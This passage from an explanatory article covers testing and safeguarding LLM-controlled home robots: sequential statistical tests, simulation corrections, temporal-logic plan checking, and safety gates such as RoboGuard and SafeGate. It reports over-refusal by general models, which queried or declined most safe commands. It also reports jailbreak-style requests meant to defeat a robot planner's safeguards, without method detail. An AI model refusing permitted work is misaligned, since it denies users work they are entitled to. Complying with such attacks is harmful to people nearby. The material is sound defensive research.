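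7. Test rare hazards separately. A child might never run in front of the robot during 300 ordinary deliveries, so the tester has to stage that event with a dummy and report its results on their own.

### Stopping early without cheating

A sequential test lets the tester check the results after every attempt and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The statistician Abraham Wald's classic version compares two hypotheses. For example, a buyer might want to accept a robot that succeeds 99% of the time and reject one that succeeds 95% of the time.

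The tester tracks how many times more likely the results are with a 99% success rate than with a 95% success rate. This ratio starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.04, and each failure multiplies it by 0.01 ÷ 0.05, or 0.2. The robot passes when the ratio reaches 19 and fails when it drops to 1/19, which keeps the risk of each wrong decision to about 5% or less.

Under this rule, a robot passes after 72 successes in a row, and each failure adds 39 to the number of successes it needs. It fails the test if two of its first eight attempts fail. The test takes about 110 attempts on average for a robot at 99% and about 80 for one at 95%. A fixed-length test with similar error risks takes 181 attempts and allows up to four failures. For a robot at 97%, which is between the two hypotheses, the test takes longer on average than for a robot at either, so testers often also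 set a maximum number of attempts.

Researchers also use sequential tests to compare two robots. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) develops one with a nearly optimal stopping rule. It notes that Barnard's test, a powerful method for a fixed number of attempts, offers no direct way to choose that number beforehand. *Physical AI* cites a sequential method that uses 10 to 50 attempts and saves up to 32% of them without losing accuracy. Such savings help a laboratory that resets every scene by hand, but they don't make it practical to test for a target of 99.99%.

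### What simulation can add

A simulator can run thousands of deliveries overnight, but its estimate is only as good as its resemblance to the real room. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) asks whether a few real attempts and many simulated ones can together give a valid interval for real performance. One solution is to run some of the same situations both ways and use the difference as a correction:

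corrected rate = simulated rate over all situations + average of (real result − simulated result) over the paired situations

If the tea robot succeeds in 92% of 10,000 simulated deliveries, a tester can correct that rate by repeating 100 of them in a real room. If the simulated robot succeeded in 93 of those 100 and the real one succeeds in 85, the average difference is −8 percentage points, which lowers the 92% to a corrected rate of 84%.

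The uncertainty in the correction depends on how often the simulated and real results disagree. If they disagree in 12 of the 100 cases, the variance of the differences is 0.114, compared with 0.128 for the real results alone, so the 10,000 simulated deliveries reduce the number of real ones needed by only about 11%. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports reductions of up to a quarter when simulated and real outcomes are closely correlated, and none when the correlation is near zero.

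Simulation is more useful for finding weaknesses. NVIDIA's RoboLab platform varies many features of a scene at once and estimates which ones correlate with failure. In its 120 tabletop tasks, vague instructions consistently led to failures, and no model completed more than four complex subtasks in sequence. Testers can then focus their limited real-world trials on vague instructions. NVIDIA cautions that a model tuned and tested in the same simulated scenes may have memorised them.

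### The million-hour problem

If dangerous failures occur at random at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this to 0.05 gives

T = 3.0 ÷ λ

Showing that a robot has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, the upper limit for performance level d, therefore takes about 3 million hours of operation without one. One robot running day and night would need 342 years. A thousand would need about four months, but they would have to run near people in realistic conditions, exposing those people to the risk being measured. If one dangerous failure occurred, the test would need 4.7 million hours in total. A software update that changed the robot's behaviour would, strictly speaking, restart the count of hours.

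Engineers therefore combine smaller pieces of evidence. They use the known failure rates of relays, brakes and sensors to calculate how often a combination of faults would disable the protection. Limits on speed and force make the robot's safety depend less on the learned model, but they don't establish how often the model itself creates danger.

Part of that question becomes testable if the engineers separate how often a hazardous situation arises from how often the robot handles it badly:

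dangerous failures per hour = hazardous situations per hour × chance that the robot mishandles one

If a child steps into the tea robot's path once every 100 hours, the robot may mishandle at most one such encounter in 10,000 to stay within one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing this takes 29,956 staged encounters with a dummy and no failure. At one a minute, this would take about 500 hours, which is laborious but possible. The result depends on how accurate the estimate of once every 100 hours is and how realistic the dummy is. The tests also don't cover hazards that nobody thought to stage, such as a child hiding under a blanket.

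Near misses provide earlier warning than injuries because they are more common. Ando proposes measuring their rate, how often the robot rejects unsafe instructions, and how quickly it recovers from faults. He also wants robots to record near misses and interventions while they work so that engineers can reconstruct rare events in simulation. If near misses double after an update, engineers know something has gone wrong. But they can't convert the near-miss rate into an injury rate until they know how many near misses occur for each injury, and nobody has that ratio for home robots trained with machine learning. Monitoring after release can narrow the uncertainty further.

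### Success rates in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's early 2026 review collects many of the best-known figures. Several concern Dyna Robotics, which makes two-armed robots for laundries and hotels, and Physical Intelligence, which builds general-purpose models for other companies' robots. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (Physical Intelligence, 2025) gives the original result for the company's hardest tasks. Physical Intelligence (2026) adds a newer result from Ultra, which uses Physical Intelligence's model to pack orders.

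| Work | Reported result | Attempts | Setting | Who measured it | New objects or places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyna: napkins | 99.4% success | 700 to over 850 in 24 hours | Company test | Dyna | None reported in this run |
| Dyna: towels | 99% accepted | Over 200,000 in three months | Commercial laundry | Not stated | Ten clients, uniform items |
| Physical Intelligence: hardest tasks | 52% average success | Not given | Company tests | Physical Intelligence | No other locks or doors shown |
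| Physical Intelligence: T-shirts and shorts | 95% success | Not given with the result | Company tests | Physical Intelligence | Starting positions varied |
| Figure: parcels | About 95% accuracy | One hour, no parcel count | Demonstration on a conveyor | Figure | No other parcel types shown |
| Warehouse picking | Above 99%, possibly 99.9% | None given | Working warehouses | Roboticists' estimates in interviews | Many kinds of goods |
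| Ultra: order packing | 96.4% autonomy | One full shift | Customer's warehouse | Ultra | Varied real orders |

SiliconANGLE (2025) describes the napkin run as an internal test of more than 700 napkins, while RoboticsTomorrow (2025) reports more than 800 and *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins* (Pierce, 2025) reports more than 850. If the total was 850, a success rate of 99.4% means five failures, or about one every five hours. The 95% interval runs from 98.6% to 99.8%, and it hardly changes if the total was 700. The run therefore falls slightly short of proving a 99% success rate. Proving that would take about 1,050 napkins with five failures. All the attempts also used one pair of arms on one kind of task in one day, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

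Dyna's robots worked without human intervention throughout that run. According to Robotics and Automation News (2025), they have also worked at a customer's site where they had never trained. This is evidence that the skill carries over to new places, but the 99.4% figure comes from the internal run.

The towel sample is so large that chance contributes an error of less than 0.05 percentage points. The more important question is what the 99% includes, because Epoch AI calls it a "quality acceptance rate", which may leave out towels that the robot dropped or that a person had to finish. The figure is strong evidence that the robot can do useful work on uniform items for months, but weaker evidence of how often it fails without help.

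The average of 52% covers everyday tasks such as using a key, making a peanut butter sandwich and washing a greasy pan. Physical Intelligence adapted its model to each task, usually with less than nine hours of data, and did not try to make it as reliable as possible. The model's average "task progress", which gives credit for completing part of a task, was 72%. Partial completion can be of little use to the owner, as when a robot gets the key into the lock but doesn't turn it.

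Epoch AI reports that success fell from 95% on T-shirts and shorts to 75% on harder items like jeans, but the harder item in the π*0.6 measurements was a button-up shirt. The robot had trained on 11 types of clothing, including jeans, but the test used only the shirt so that results would vary less. The 75% therefore applies to one difficult garment and can't be used as an average for a basket of mixed laundry.

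The blog post about the same model, Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025), shows longer runs. The robot made espresso from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, and assembled and labelled 59 boxes in a chocolate factory. Showing a 95% success rate takes 59 attempts without a failure, so the factory run could show no more than that, even if every box was right on the first attempt.

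How much Figure's parcel run proves depends on the number of parcels, which Epoch AI doesn't give. With 100 parcels, the interval around 95% accuracy would run from 89% to 98%, while with 1,000 it would run from 93.5% to 96.2%. The footage was uncut, so Figure couldn't have selected the best moments within the hour, but it could still have chosen its best hour. The warehouse estimates of above 99% come without a count. They are plausible for robots in steady commercial use, but a buyer should ask for the logs.

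Ultra's 96.4% is a different measure. Weave, a laundry-robot company in the same post, reports autonomy as a share of total time. If Ultra does the same, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. They could have stepped in once for the whole 17 minutes or a hundred times for ten seconds each, and the success rate per order would be very different in each case.

Research results from 2026 are lower, often because the tasks or conditions are less familiar to the robot. Hugging Face's *Unfolding Robotics* (2026) reports 90% success at folding a random T-shirt after training on about 131 hours of recorded demonstrations. With the best method in *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding*, the robot assembled a gear in 25 of 30 attempts and removed the lid of a laboratory dish in 20 of 30.

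Changing the scene can lower a robot's success rate by more than the difference between two competing models. *Rethinking World-Action Model for Compositional and In-Context Robotic Manipulation* (Gong, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested one model in simulation, where it succeeded in 82.0% of attempts in clean scenes and 67.0% in randomised ones. A buyer whose kitchen resembles the randomised scenes would see almost twice as many failures as the clean-scene figure suggests, however many attempts went into measuring it.

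## Turning an instruction into rules and checking the plan

A test measures how often a robot fails, but it doesn't stop the robot from carrying out a bad plan. Software can check each plan before the robot moves, but someone must first turn the instruction into rules with exact meanings. The tea instruction was "bring the hot tea to the person in the armchair and do not pass close to the child".

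### Writing the instruction in temporal logic

The first step is to define facts that are either true or false at any moment, which logicians call atomic propositions. The tea task needs three:

- *tea at armchair*: the cup is on the side table by the armchair, and the robot has let go of it
- *holding tea*: the cup is in the robot's hand
- *near child*: the robot or the cup is less than 1.0 m from the child

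Linear temporal logic combines such facts with operators for order and time. The tea instruction becomes

F (tea at armchair) ∧ G (holding tea → ¬ near child)

In words, eventually the tea is at the armchair, and always, while holding the tea, the robot is not near the child.

| Symbol | Read as | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| F | eventually | True at some moment, now or later |
| G | always | True at every moment from now on |
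| ∧ | and | Both parts must be true |
| ¬ | not | The fact must be false |
| → | if … then | Broken only if the first part is true and the second is false |

The "if" lets the robot walk past the child with an empty hand. The formula needs both halves, because a robot could satisfy the G half by never moving and the F half by carrying the tea straight across the child's rug.

Two more operators are X, for "next", and U, for "until". Once the robot has lifted the cup, "holding tea U tea at armchair" requires it to deliver the tea and to keep hold of the cup until then.

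A single bad moment proves that the robot has broken an "always" rule, but no finite plan can prove that it will obey the rule for ever. Many planners therefore use only "co-safe" formulas, which a finite plan can satisfy. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models*, exclude the "always" operator for this reason. The tea formula can be rewritten with "until" instead:

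(holding tea → ¬ near child) U (tea at armchair)

This version restricts the robot only until the delivery. If someone later asks it to take the half-full cup away, the robot needs a new formula.

### Checking a plan with an automaton

Standard software can convert the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states as the facts change. For a finite plan, the original tea formula needs three states. The automaton starts in "waiting" and moves to "delivered" when the tea is at the armchair. If the robot is ever holding the tea near the child, the automaton moves to "violated" and stays there. A plan passes only if the automaton ends in "delivered", the accepting state.

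| Step | Plan A, along the far wall: true facts | State | Plan B, across the rug: true facts | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the counter | None | Waiting | None | Waiting |
| Grasp and lift the cup | Holding tea | Waiting | Holding tea | Waiting |
| Walk to the armchair | Holding tea | Waiting | Holding tea, near child | Violated |
| Set the cup down and let go | Tea at armchair | Delivered | Tea at armchair | Violated |

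The automaton accepts plan A and rejects plan B, although both deliver the tea. It would also reject a plan that stopped after lifting the cup, because that plan ends in "waiting".

The result depends on how often the software checks the facts. In plan B, the robot is far from the child at the start and end of the walk, so a program that checked only those two moments would accept the plan. *Plug in the Safety Chip*, by Yang, Raman and colleagues, avoids this by tracking every fact at each action and between actions.

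Real tasks can need much larger automata. In *SELP*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues created drone tasks with many rules about the order of visits, and the automata for these tasks averaged 354 states and about 21,000 transitions. Software can still follow such an automaton exactly, but a language model asked to judge plans is less dependable. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4, an older model, approved 38 of 45 invalid plans for stacking blocks.

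### Checking preconditions

Some checks don't need temporal logic at all. Every action has preconditions, which are the facts that must be true before it can work, and effects, which are the facts it changes. Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, use them to check plans that a language model has written for household tasks. Their program keeps a record of the robot's situation in five fields, named arrived, found, holding, opened and on. Its most common rules are:

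- To pick something up, the robot must have found an object and have an empty hand.
- To place something, it must be holding an object and have arrived at the right location.
- To open, close or switch something on or off, it must have found that object.
- To put something into a container, it must have opened the container.

The program goes through the plan in order. If an action's preconditions are true, it updates the record with the action's effects and moves on. Otherwise it stops and returns an error from a fixed list, such as picking up an object before finding it. The language model then uses the error to correct the plan. The program is about 250 lines long. It takes 0.008 milliseconds per plan, so it adds almost no delay.

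SAGE also limits how much the language model has to rewrite when an action fails. It divides each task into two to five sub-goals, such as fetching the cup and delivering it. If the robot fails while delivering the cup, the model rewrites only the remaining steps of the delivery. The published procedure checks the rewritten steps once and has the model correct them if they break a rule, but it doesn't check the correction. A robot using this procedure should check the corrected steps before acting on them.

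Checking preconditions shows that the robot can carry out a plan, but not that the plan does what the user wanted. A plan to put the tea in the fridge would pass this check if the robot opened the fridge first. Plan B would also pass, because none of the five fields records the distance to the child. An engineer could add a field for that distance and a rule that uses it.

### Building the plan from the formula

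Instead of checking a finished plan, software can use the formula to construct one. Every plan it produces then satisfies the formula, which engineers call "correct by construction". Quartey, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models*, do this with a system called LIMP. It would handle the tea task as follows:

1. A language model translates the instruction into a temporal logic formula about objects. It then rewrites the formula in terms of three robot skills, called near, pick and release.
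2. The rewritten formula identifies objects by their position relative to others. "The cup next to the kettle" would distinguish the hot tea from a cup of cold tea elsewhere.
3. A vision-language model finds all the cups and kettles in images that the robot has already taken of the room. Software then discards any cup that isn't next to a kettle.
4. The software converts the formula into an automaton and looks for a path to the accepting state. Each transition on that path gives the robot a skill to use or a place to go. When the robot has to walk, the planner treats the area around the child as an obstacle, like a wall.

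An engineer can set the distance that counts as near, or the language model can infer it from the instruction. If the model infers it, the one-metre limit is another guess that could be wrong.

*LTLCodeGen* (Rabiei, Kumar A.R. and colleagues) uses a similar method to plan routes for a wheeled robot. Language models write Python more reliably than temporal logic, so the model writes a short Python program that prints the logic formula. If the program contains an error, the model receives Python's error message and tries again. The resulting formula always has valid syntax, but it can still have the wrong meaning.

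LTLCodeGen then searches for a route through pairs of map positions and automaton states. A spot beside the rug appears twice in the search, once for before the robot has visited the counter and once for after. The planner can therefore let the robot pass the child on the way to fetch the tea but not on the way back. It returns the shortest route that ends in the accepting state, or no route if none exists.

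Its facts are about classes of object, such as whether the robot is within a set distance of any chair. In the real-world tests by Rabiei and colleagues, the map had a single class for people, so a robot told to keep a metre away from the child would also have to keep a metre away from the adult in the armchair, and couldn't deliver the tea. LIMP's descriptions could tell the two people apart by where they are.

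### Blocking bad actions as the model writes the plan

SELP lets a language model write the plan but removes choices that would break the rules. It first has to turn the instruction into a logical formula. A model rewords the instruction 20 times, and a model trained for translation writes 10 formulas for each version, giving 200 in total. Software then groups formulas that are logically equivalent, such as "always not near the child" and "not eventually near the child". SELP uses a formula from the largest group.

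It then converts that formula into an automaton and updates the automaton's state after each action the planner proposes. If the automaton can no longer reach an accepting state, SELP sets the probability of that action to zero and the planner chooses again. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a drone must visit landmark B before landmark A, but the planner gives A a probability of 75% and B only 19%. Once SELP removes A, the probability of B rises to 76%.

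This check shows that the rules still allow the task to be finished, but it doesn't take the room's layout into account. If a sofa blocks the route along the far wall, the check would still pass because the automaton can reach "delivered", even though the robot can't reach the armchair. LTLCodeGen would find this problem before the robot set off, because its search includes the map.

Yang, Raman and colleagues argue that a model told only that an action is forbidden will probably propose a similar one. Their system, Safety Chip, therefore uses a language model to explain which rule the action broke, then prompts the planner for another action. Only the automaton determines whether an action is allowed, so a poor explanation can waste time but can't let a forbidden action through.

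### Adding safety rules that the user didn't mention

LIMP, LTLCodeGen and SELP take their rules from the user's instruction. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a safeguard whose rules apply whatever the user asks for. The robot's designer writes general rules in ordinary language, such as not harming anyone and avoiding hazardous areas. A separate language model applies these rules to a map of the robot's current surroundings, which lists regions, the objects in them and the connections between them. This model isn't given the user's instruction, so the instruction can't influence how it applies the rules.

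If a child is on the rug and the robot is holding hot tea, the model might write a formula that forbids the robot from entering the rug region. Software combines this with the formulas for the other rules, converts the result into an automaton and checks the proposed plan against it. If the automaton accepts the plan, the robot carries it out unchanged. Otherwise RoboGuard replaces the plan with the safety formula.

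The aim is to follow the original plan as closely as the rules allow. The published algorithm is simple and either keeps the whole plan or returns only the safety formula. A robot could obey "never enter the rug region" by standing still, so the planner may have to try again before the robot brings the tea.

RoboGuard updates its rules as the map changes. In a test on a wheeled robot, it began with an empty map and no restrictions, then added a restriction when the robot's mapping software detected a person. So it can't protect a child the robot hasn't yet detected.

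| System | Source of the rules | What happens to a plan that breaks them | If the user forgets to mention the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | Preconditions of the robot's actions | A language model rewrites the faulty part | No rule about the child |
| LIMP and LTLCodeGen | The instruction | The planner never produces such a plan | No rule about the child |
| SELP | The instruction | The planner has to choose another action | No rule about the child |
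| RoboGuard | General safety rules and the current map | The safety formula replaces the plan | The model may still infer a rule |

RoboGuard's last advantage depends on how well its language model identifies dangers. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the software always enforces the safety formula, and they trace the remaining failures to formulas that didn't capture the danger. Some of their tests required the model to identify a hammer as a possible weapon. In the tea task, it would have to identify a cup as something that can scald someone.

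### When the formula mistranslates the instruction

A proof that a plan satisfies a formula can be correct while the robot still does the wrong thing. The formula may not match the instruction, a symbol may refer to the wrong object, or the model of the world may leave out something important. These three formulas all have valid syntax, but each misinterprets the tea instruction:

| Formula | What the robot may or may not do |
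|---|---|
| F (tea at armchair ∧ ¬ near child) | It may carry the tea past the child, as long as it is far enough away at some moment when the tea is on the table. |
| F (tea at armchair) ∧ G (¬ near child) | It may never go near the child, even with an empty hand. |
| F (tea at armchair) | It may take any route. |

The first and last would let the robot carry out plan B. The middle one would lead it to reject safe plans.

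One remedy is to have a person check the translation. LIMP uses fixed rules to turn the structure of the automaton back into English, shows it to the user and sends any corrections to the language model. Yang, Raman and colleagues have an expert check the formula itself, and they cite research showing that even experts find it easier to check a formula than to write one. But a hurried user could easily approve "deliver the tea while away from the child" without noticing that it restricts only the moment of delivery, and few people would want to check 20 such descriptions a day.

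SELP's voting requires no effort from the user, but it helps only if the model's mistakes vary between attempts. If each attempt at translating a sentence independently has a 60% chance of being correct, the majority of 200 attempts will be correct more than 99% of the time. If the model instead gets the same 60% of sentences right every time and the other 40% wrong every time, voting leaves its accuracy at 60%.

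Another option is to limit the errors the translator can make. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) divides translation into questions with predefined answers. This method suits robots that have limited computing power and can't rely on the cloud. It guarantees valid syntax, but the model can still choose the wrong answer.

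### Limiting the share of wrong formulas

None of these methods shows how often wrong formulas will get through. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses examples with known answers, can set a limit on that rate. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of it to decide whether a robot should act on a formula or decline the instruction.

The system gives each formula a suspicion score from 0 to 1, which is the average of two measurements. For the first, a language model translates the formula back into English, and a model judges how well the result matches the original instruction. The second measures how much repeated translations of the same instruction disagree. The system accepts formulas that score at or below a threshold.

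To set the threshold, engineers collect n instructions with known correct formulas and run the translator on all of them. They then choose the highest threshold that satisfies

(wrong formulas accepted + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

Here, α is the largest tolerable share of instructions for which the robot acts on a wrong formula. With 199 examples and a limit of 5%, the threshold may let through up to nine wrong formulas, because 10 ÷ 200 is 5%. A limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 examples. With only 199, the left side is at least 1 ÷ 200, or 0.5%, even if the system accepts no wrong formulas, so the system would decline every instruction.

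An ordinary test for 99.9% reliability needs about three times as many examples as the conformal method, but it provides a stronger guarantee. The conformal limit holds only on average over all the sets of examples the engineers might have collected, so the threshold from one particular set can let through errors at a rate higher than α.

The limit also applies to all instructions, including those the system declines. If it declines half of them and α is 5%, up to 10% of the formulas it accepts could be wrong. How many it has to decline depends on how well the score separates good formulas from bad ones. If the translator is wrong 20% of the time and the limit is 5%, the system could accept 85% of instructions with a score that separates them perfectly, but only 25% with a score that doesn't separate them at all.

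The guarantee assumes that later instructions don't differ systematically from the examples. If engineers collect examples from adults and a child then gives the orders, the limit may no longer hold. Wang, Luo and colleagues add a filter that rejects unfamiliar instructions before translation. But "take it to the usual place" may look familiar and still mean something different in each home.

*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines conformal prediction with requests for help. It builds a formula one symbol at a time, prompting a language model several times for the next symbol. It keeps every answer whose frequency exceeds a threshold set with calibration examples. Suppose seven of ten answers are "always" and three are "eventually". With a 25% threshold, both remain, so the system consults a second model and keeps only the answers that both models support. If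 more than one is left, the user chooses.

In one comparison, consulting the second model before the user reduced the share of formulas that needed the user's help from 36.5% to 4%. Engineers can choose the share of instructions that the system must translate correctly, such as 95%. This guarantee holds only if the calibration examples and later instructions come independently from the same source and users choose the right answer when asked.

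### When a symbol refers to the wrong object

Suppose the formula is right, but the robot's vision model labels the child as a doll. The software then evaluates *near child* as false all the way across the rug, so the automaton ends in "delivered" and accepts plan B. Translating the instruction another 200 times wouldn't help, because the error is in the vision model's label.

Quartey and colleagues identify mislabelled objects as the main source of error when LIMP links words to things in the room. Users can inspect a 3D map of the labelled objects, but LIMP doesn't let them correct a wrong label interactively. A user might notice that the child is missing from the map, but the map could be out of date as soon as the child moved. Safety Chip's guarantee depends on the software always having correct information about which facts are true. In simulated tests, it could get the positions and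 states of objects directly from the simulator, but a real robot has to work them out with its sensors.

Conformal prediction can also help with uncertain labels. Instead of a single label, the vision model could return a set such as "doll or child", and the robot could treat the object as a child. But the guarantee is an average over all objects, so it can hold even if the model makes the most dangerous errors often. If children make up less than 1% of the objects in the examples, a vision model could mislabel every one of them and still label 99% of objects correctly.

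Engineers can calibrate the system separately for children, but the lowest limit they can guarantee then depends on how many examples of children they have. Wang, Luo and colleagues note the same trade-off when they calibrate groups of instructions separately. With 99 examples in a group, the lowest limit is 1%, however many examples the other groups contain.

A simpler solution is to make the rule depend less on the label, just as the laser scanner stops the robot for anything in its zone. The robot could keep a metre away from anything that might be a person, including dolls, or from every object on the floor, but it would then take longer routes and refuse some instructions needlessly.

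### When the model of the world leaves something out

Even with the right formula and labels, a check covers only what the model of the world includes. The tea plan assumes the child stays on the rug. If the robot takes ten seconds to reach the armchair, a child crawling at half a metre per second could move five metres, possibly into the robot's path. RoboGuard can repeat its check as the map changes, but Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that it needs an accurate map.

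Plans also tend to assume that actions succeed. After the robot tries to pick up a cup, SAGE's record shows the cup in the robot's hand, even if the robot missed it. A camera check after each action, like the one used on the robot that made smoothies, can correct the record, but the check can also be wrong.

The same assumption limits what conformal prediction can guarantee about a plan. Wang, Tong and colleagues use it to choose a robot's actions. If several actions remain plausible, the robot first requests a different sub-task from a symbolic planner, which works from explicit rules. If there is none, the robot asks the user. The guarantee assumes that the robot performs every action without error, that it knows what and where all the objects are, and that the objects don't move. Suppose 95% of its plans are right, but each of the six actions in the tea task succeeds 99% of the time. If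 the errors are independent, about 89% of deliveries will succeed.

Some dangers are hard to express as facts about a plan. Plan A passes the check whether the robot walks smoothly or turns so sharply that the tea spills. Ravichandran and colleagues note that linear temporal logic may be unsuitable when safety depends on how the robot moves. An engineer could add a rule that the cup must stay level, but software checking the plan beforehand can't predict how far the cup will tilt on a turn. The robot would have to measure the tilt as it walks and slow down before the tea spills.

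## What formal and symbolic checks change in accuracy

A checker that rejects plan B keeps the hot tea away from the child but doesn't deliver the tea. A tester needs four separate measures to find out how much a check helps, because a check can improve one and leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plan validity | Plans that follow the checker's rules ÷ all plans | The robot opens the fridge before putting the tea inside |
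| Goal achieved | Requests fulfilled ÷ all requests | The tea reaches the person in the armchair by an allowed route |
| Unsafe plans let through | Unsafe plans passed ÷ all unsafe plans | A route across the child's rug passes the check |
| Correct plans refused | Correct plans rejected ÷ all correct plans | The checker rejects the route along the far wall because the robot has mistaken a doll for the child |

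"Unsafe plans let through" is the checker's miss rate, and "correct plans refused" is its false rejection rate. The two measures of the plans themselves, whether they complete the task and whether they also obey the rules, can differ widely. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 plan simulated drone flights to a set of places, with up to five rules about the visits. The tour was completed in 78.2% of the plans, but only 37.6% of all plans both completed it and obeyed every rule, so counting only completed tours would have about doubled the planner's apparent success rate.

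### Accuracy among the plans that run

Suppose a planner writes a correct plan for 70% of requests. A checker passes 98% of the correct plans and catches 80% of the wrong ones. For 1,000 requests, the results are:

| | Correct plans | Wrong plans |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the planner | 700 | 300 |
| Passed by the checker | 686 | 60 |
| Rejected by the checker | 14 | 240 |

Of the 746 plans that run, 686 are correct, so the check raises the accuracy of executed plans from 70% to 92%. But the robot now fulfils only 68.6% of requests, slightly fewer than before, because the checker rejects 14 good plans and repairs none of the bad ones. The benefit is that wrong plans run for 6% of requests instead of 30%.

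To fulfil more requests, the robot has to try again after a rejection. If the second plan is independent of the first, the robot fulfils 68.6% of the 254 rejected requests on the second attempt, which brings the total to 86%. The checker can also miss a wrong second plan, so the share of requests that end in a wrong plan rises from 6% to 7.5%.

| Procedure | Requests fulfilled | Wrong plan runs | No plan runs |
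|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Check, no second attempt | 68.6% | 6% | 25.4% |
| Check, one independent second attempt | 86% | 7.5% | 6.5% |
| Check, independent attempts until one passes | 92% | 8% | 0% |
| Check, one second attempt, but the planner always gets the same 30% of requests wrong | 70% | 10.8% | 19.2% |

In the last row, the second attempt does more harm than good. The planner cannot produce a better plan for the requests it gets wrong, and the checker accepts some of its new wrong plans. A robot with a planner like this should ask the user after the first rejection.

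A check also becomes less attractive as the planner improves. If the planner were right 95% of the time, the same checker would reject 59 plans in 1,000, 19 of them correct. Nearly a third of its rejections would be mistakes, compared with about one in 18 for the weaker planner. But the robot would carry out only 10 wrong plans instead of 50, which may be worth rejecting 19 correct ones if a wrong plan can scald someone.

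### Valid plans that miss the goal

Bui and colleagues tested SAGE's precondition check on 38 tasks in AI2-THOR, a household simulator. They measured step success, the share of a plan's actions that the simulator accepts under its own rules rather than the check's. The check raised step success by 10.7 percentage points for a language model that writes the whole plan at once. Planners that already reasoned step by step or divided the task into parts gained between 1.6 and 8.1 points, and chance could explain each of those gains.

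Step success can rise without the robot finishing more tasks. If four actions in a ten-step plan are impossible, deleting two of them raises step success from 60% to 75% but doesn't help the robot bring the tea to the armchair. SAGE rewrites the faulty part of the plan instead of just deleting actions, but step success doesn't measure whether the new part serves the user's goal.

A second test in VirtualHome, another household simulator, suggests that it often doesn't. The test used 305 tasks and an outside benchmark's scoring. With the check on, plans had fewer redundant steps. The score for whether the simulator could carry out a plan rose by 3.6 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 3.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter one, but fell by 1.5 points for a 14-billion-parameter one. The score for reaching the right goal did not change, which fits the fact that the check has no rules about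 what the user wanted.

Bui and colleagues found the simulator's automatic goal checks unreliable, so two people, one of them an author, judged 72 plans without knowing which planner had written them. They rated end-task success at 53% for the complete SAGE system and 40% for the one-shot planner. Even with 72 plans from each planner, chance could produce a gap that large. SAGE also generated about seven times as much text as the one-shot planner, although the check itself generated none.

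All of these results come from simulation, with open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. The smaller models can run on a robot's own computer, but they break the most preconditions. A manufacturer using one has good reason to add the check, because it prevents impossible actions and has almost no overhead. The evidence for adding it is weaker when a robot relies on a large planner in the cloud.

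### Dangerous commands passed and safe ones refused

A checker's miss rate means little without its rate of false rejections. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*. In their system, SafeGate, a language model lists the hazards in a command, the surroundings and the information it has about the user. Fixed rules then determine whether SafeGate authorises the command, refuses it or requests more information.

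One evaluation compared SafeGate with SELP, RoboGuard and two general language models on 230 written commands. Of these, 83 were safe, 100 were unsafe, and most of the rest were ambiguous.

| System | Unsafe commands authorised | Safe commands authorised | Safe commands sent back with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0% | 92.8% | 4.8% |
| SELP | 26% | 85.5% | Cannot ask |
| RoboGuard | 39% | 74.7% | Cannot ask |
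| GPT-4o | 0% | 51.8% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 12.0% | 79.5% |

The two general models stopped unsafe commands as well as SafeGate did, but SafeGate let the robot do far more of the safe work. GPT-4o queried half of the harmless requests, and a household would soon switch off a robot that did that.

SafeGate did worse on the ambiguous commands, such as one to bring someone in the bedroom a bottle whose contents are unknown. It should have asked for clarification, but it did so for only 28.3% of these commands, compared with 91.3% for GPT-4o. SafeGate authorised none of the 100 unsafe commands, but with a sample of that size, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3%. The same team built both SafeGate and the benchmark, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

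The comparison is also somewhat unfair to SELP. Its rules come only from the user's instruction, so it has no basis for judging whether the request itself is dangerous. In a further test with 30 hazardous tasks in AI2-THOR, SELP authorised all ten tasks that were dangerous because information was missing. RoboGuard authorised 28 of the 30, and SafeGate authorised none. A system that refused every task would have matched SafeGate's score, because the test included no safe tasks.

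RoboGuard did much better in tests by Ravichandran and colleagues, who gave a robot planner based on GPT-4o seven kinds of harmful task, such as colliding with a person or blocking an emergency exit.

| Request | Unsafe plans carried out without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request in plain words | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Harmful request designed to defeat the planner's own safeguards | 92.3% | 2.3% |
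| The same, when the attacker can also see RoboGuard's internal state | – | 5.2% |

The fall from 92.3% to 2.3% is the best-known result, but it applies to a robot under deliberate attack. The figures for harmful requests made in plain words are more relevant to a family's ordinary use, and the planner already refused nearly all of those. These figures still don't cover a harmless request that becomes dangerous because of something in the room, such as carrying tea across the rug.

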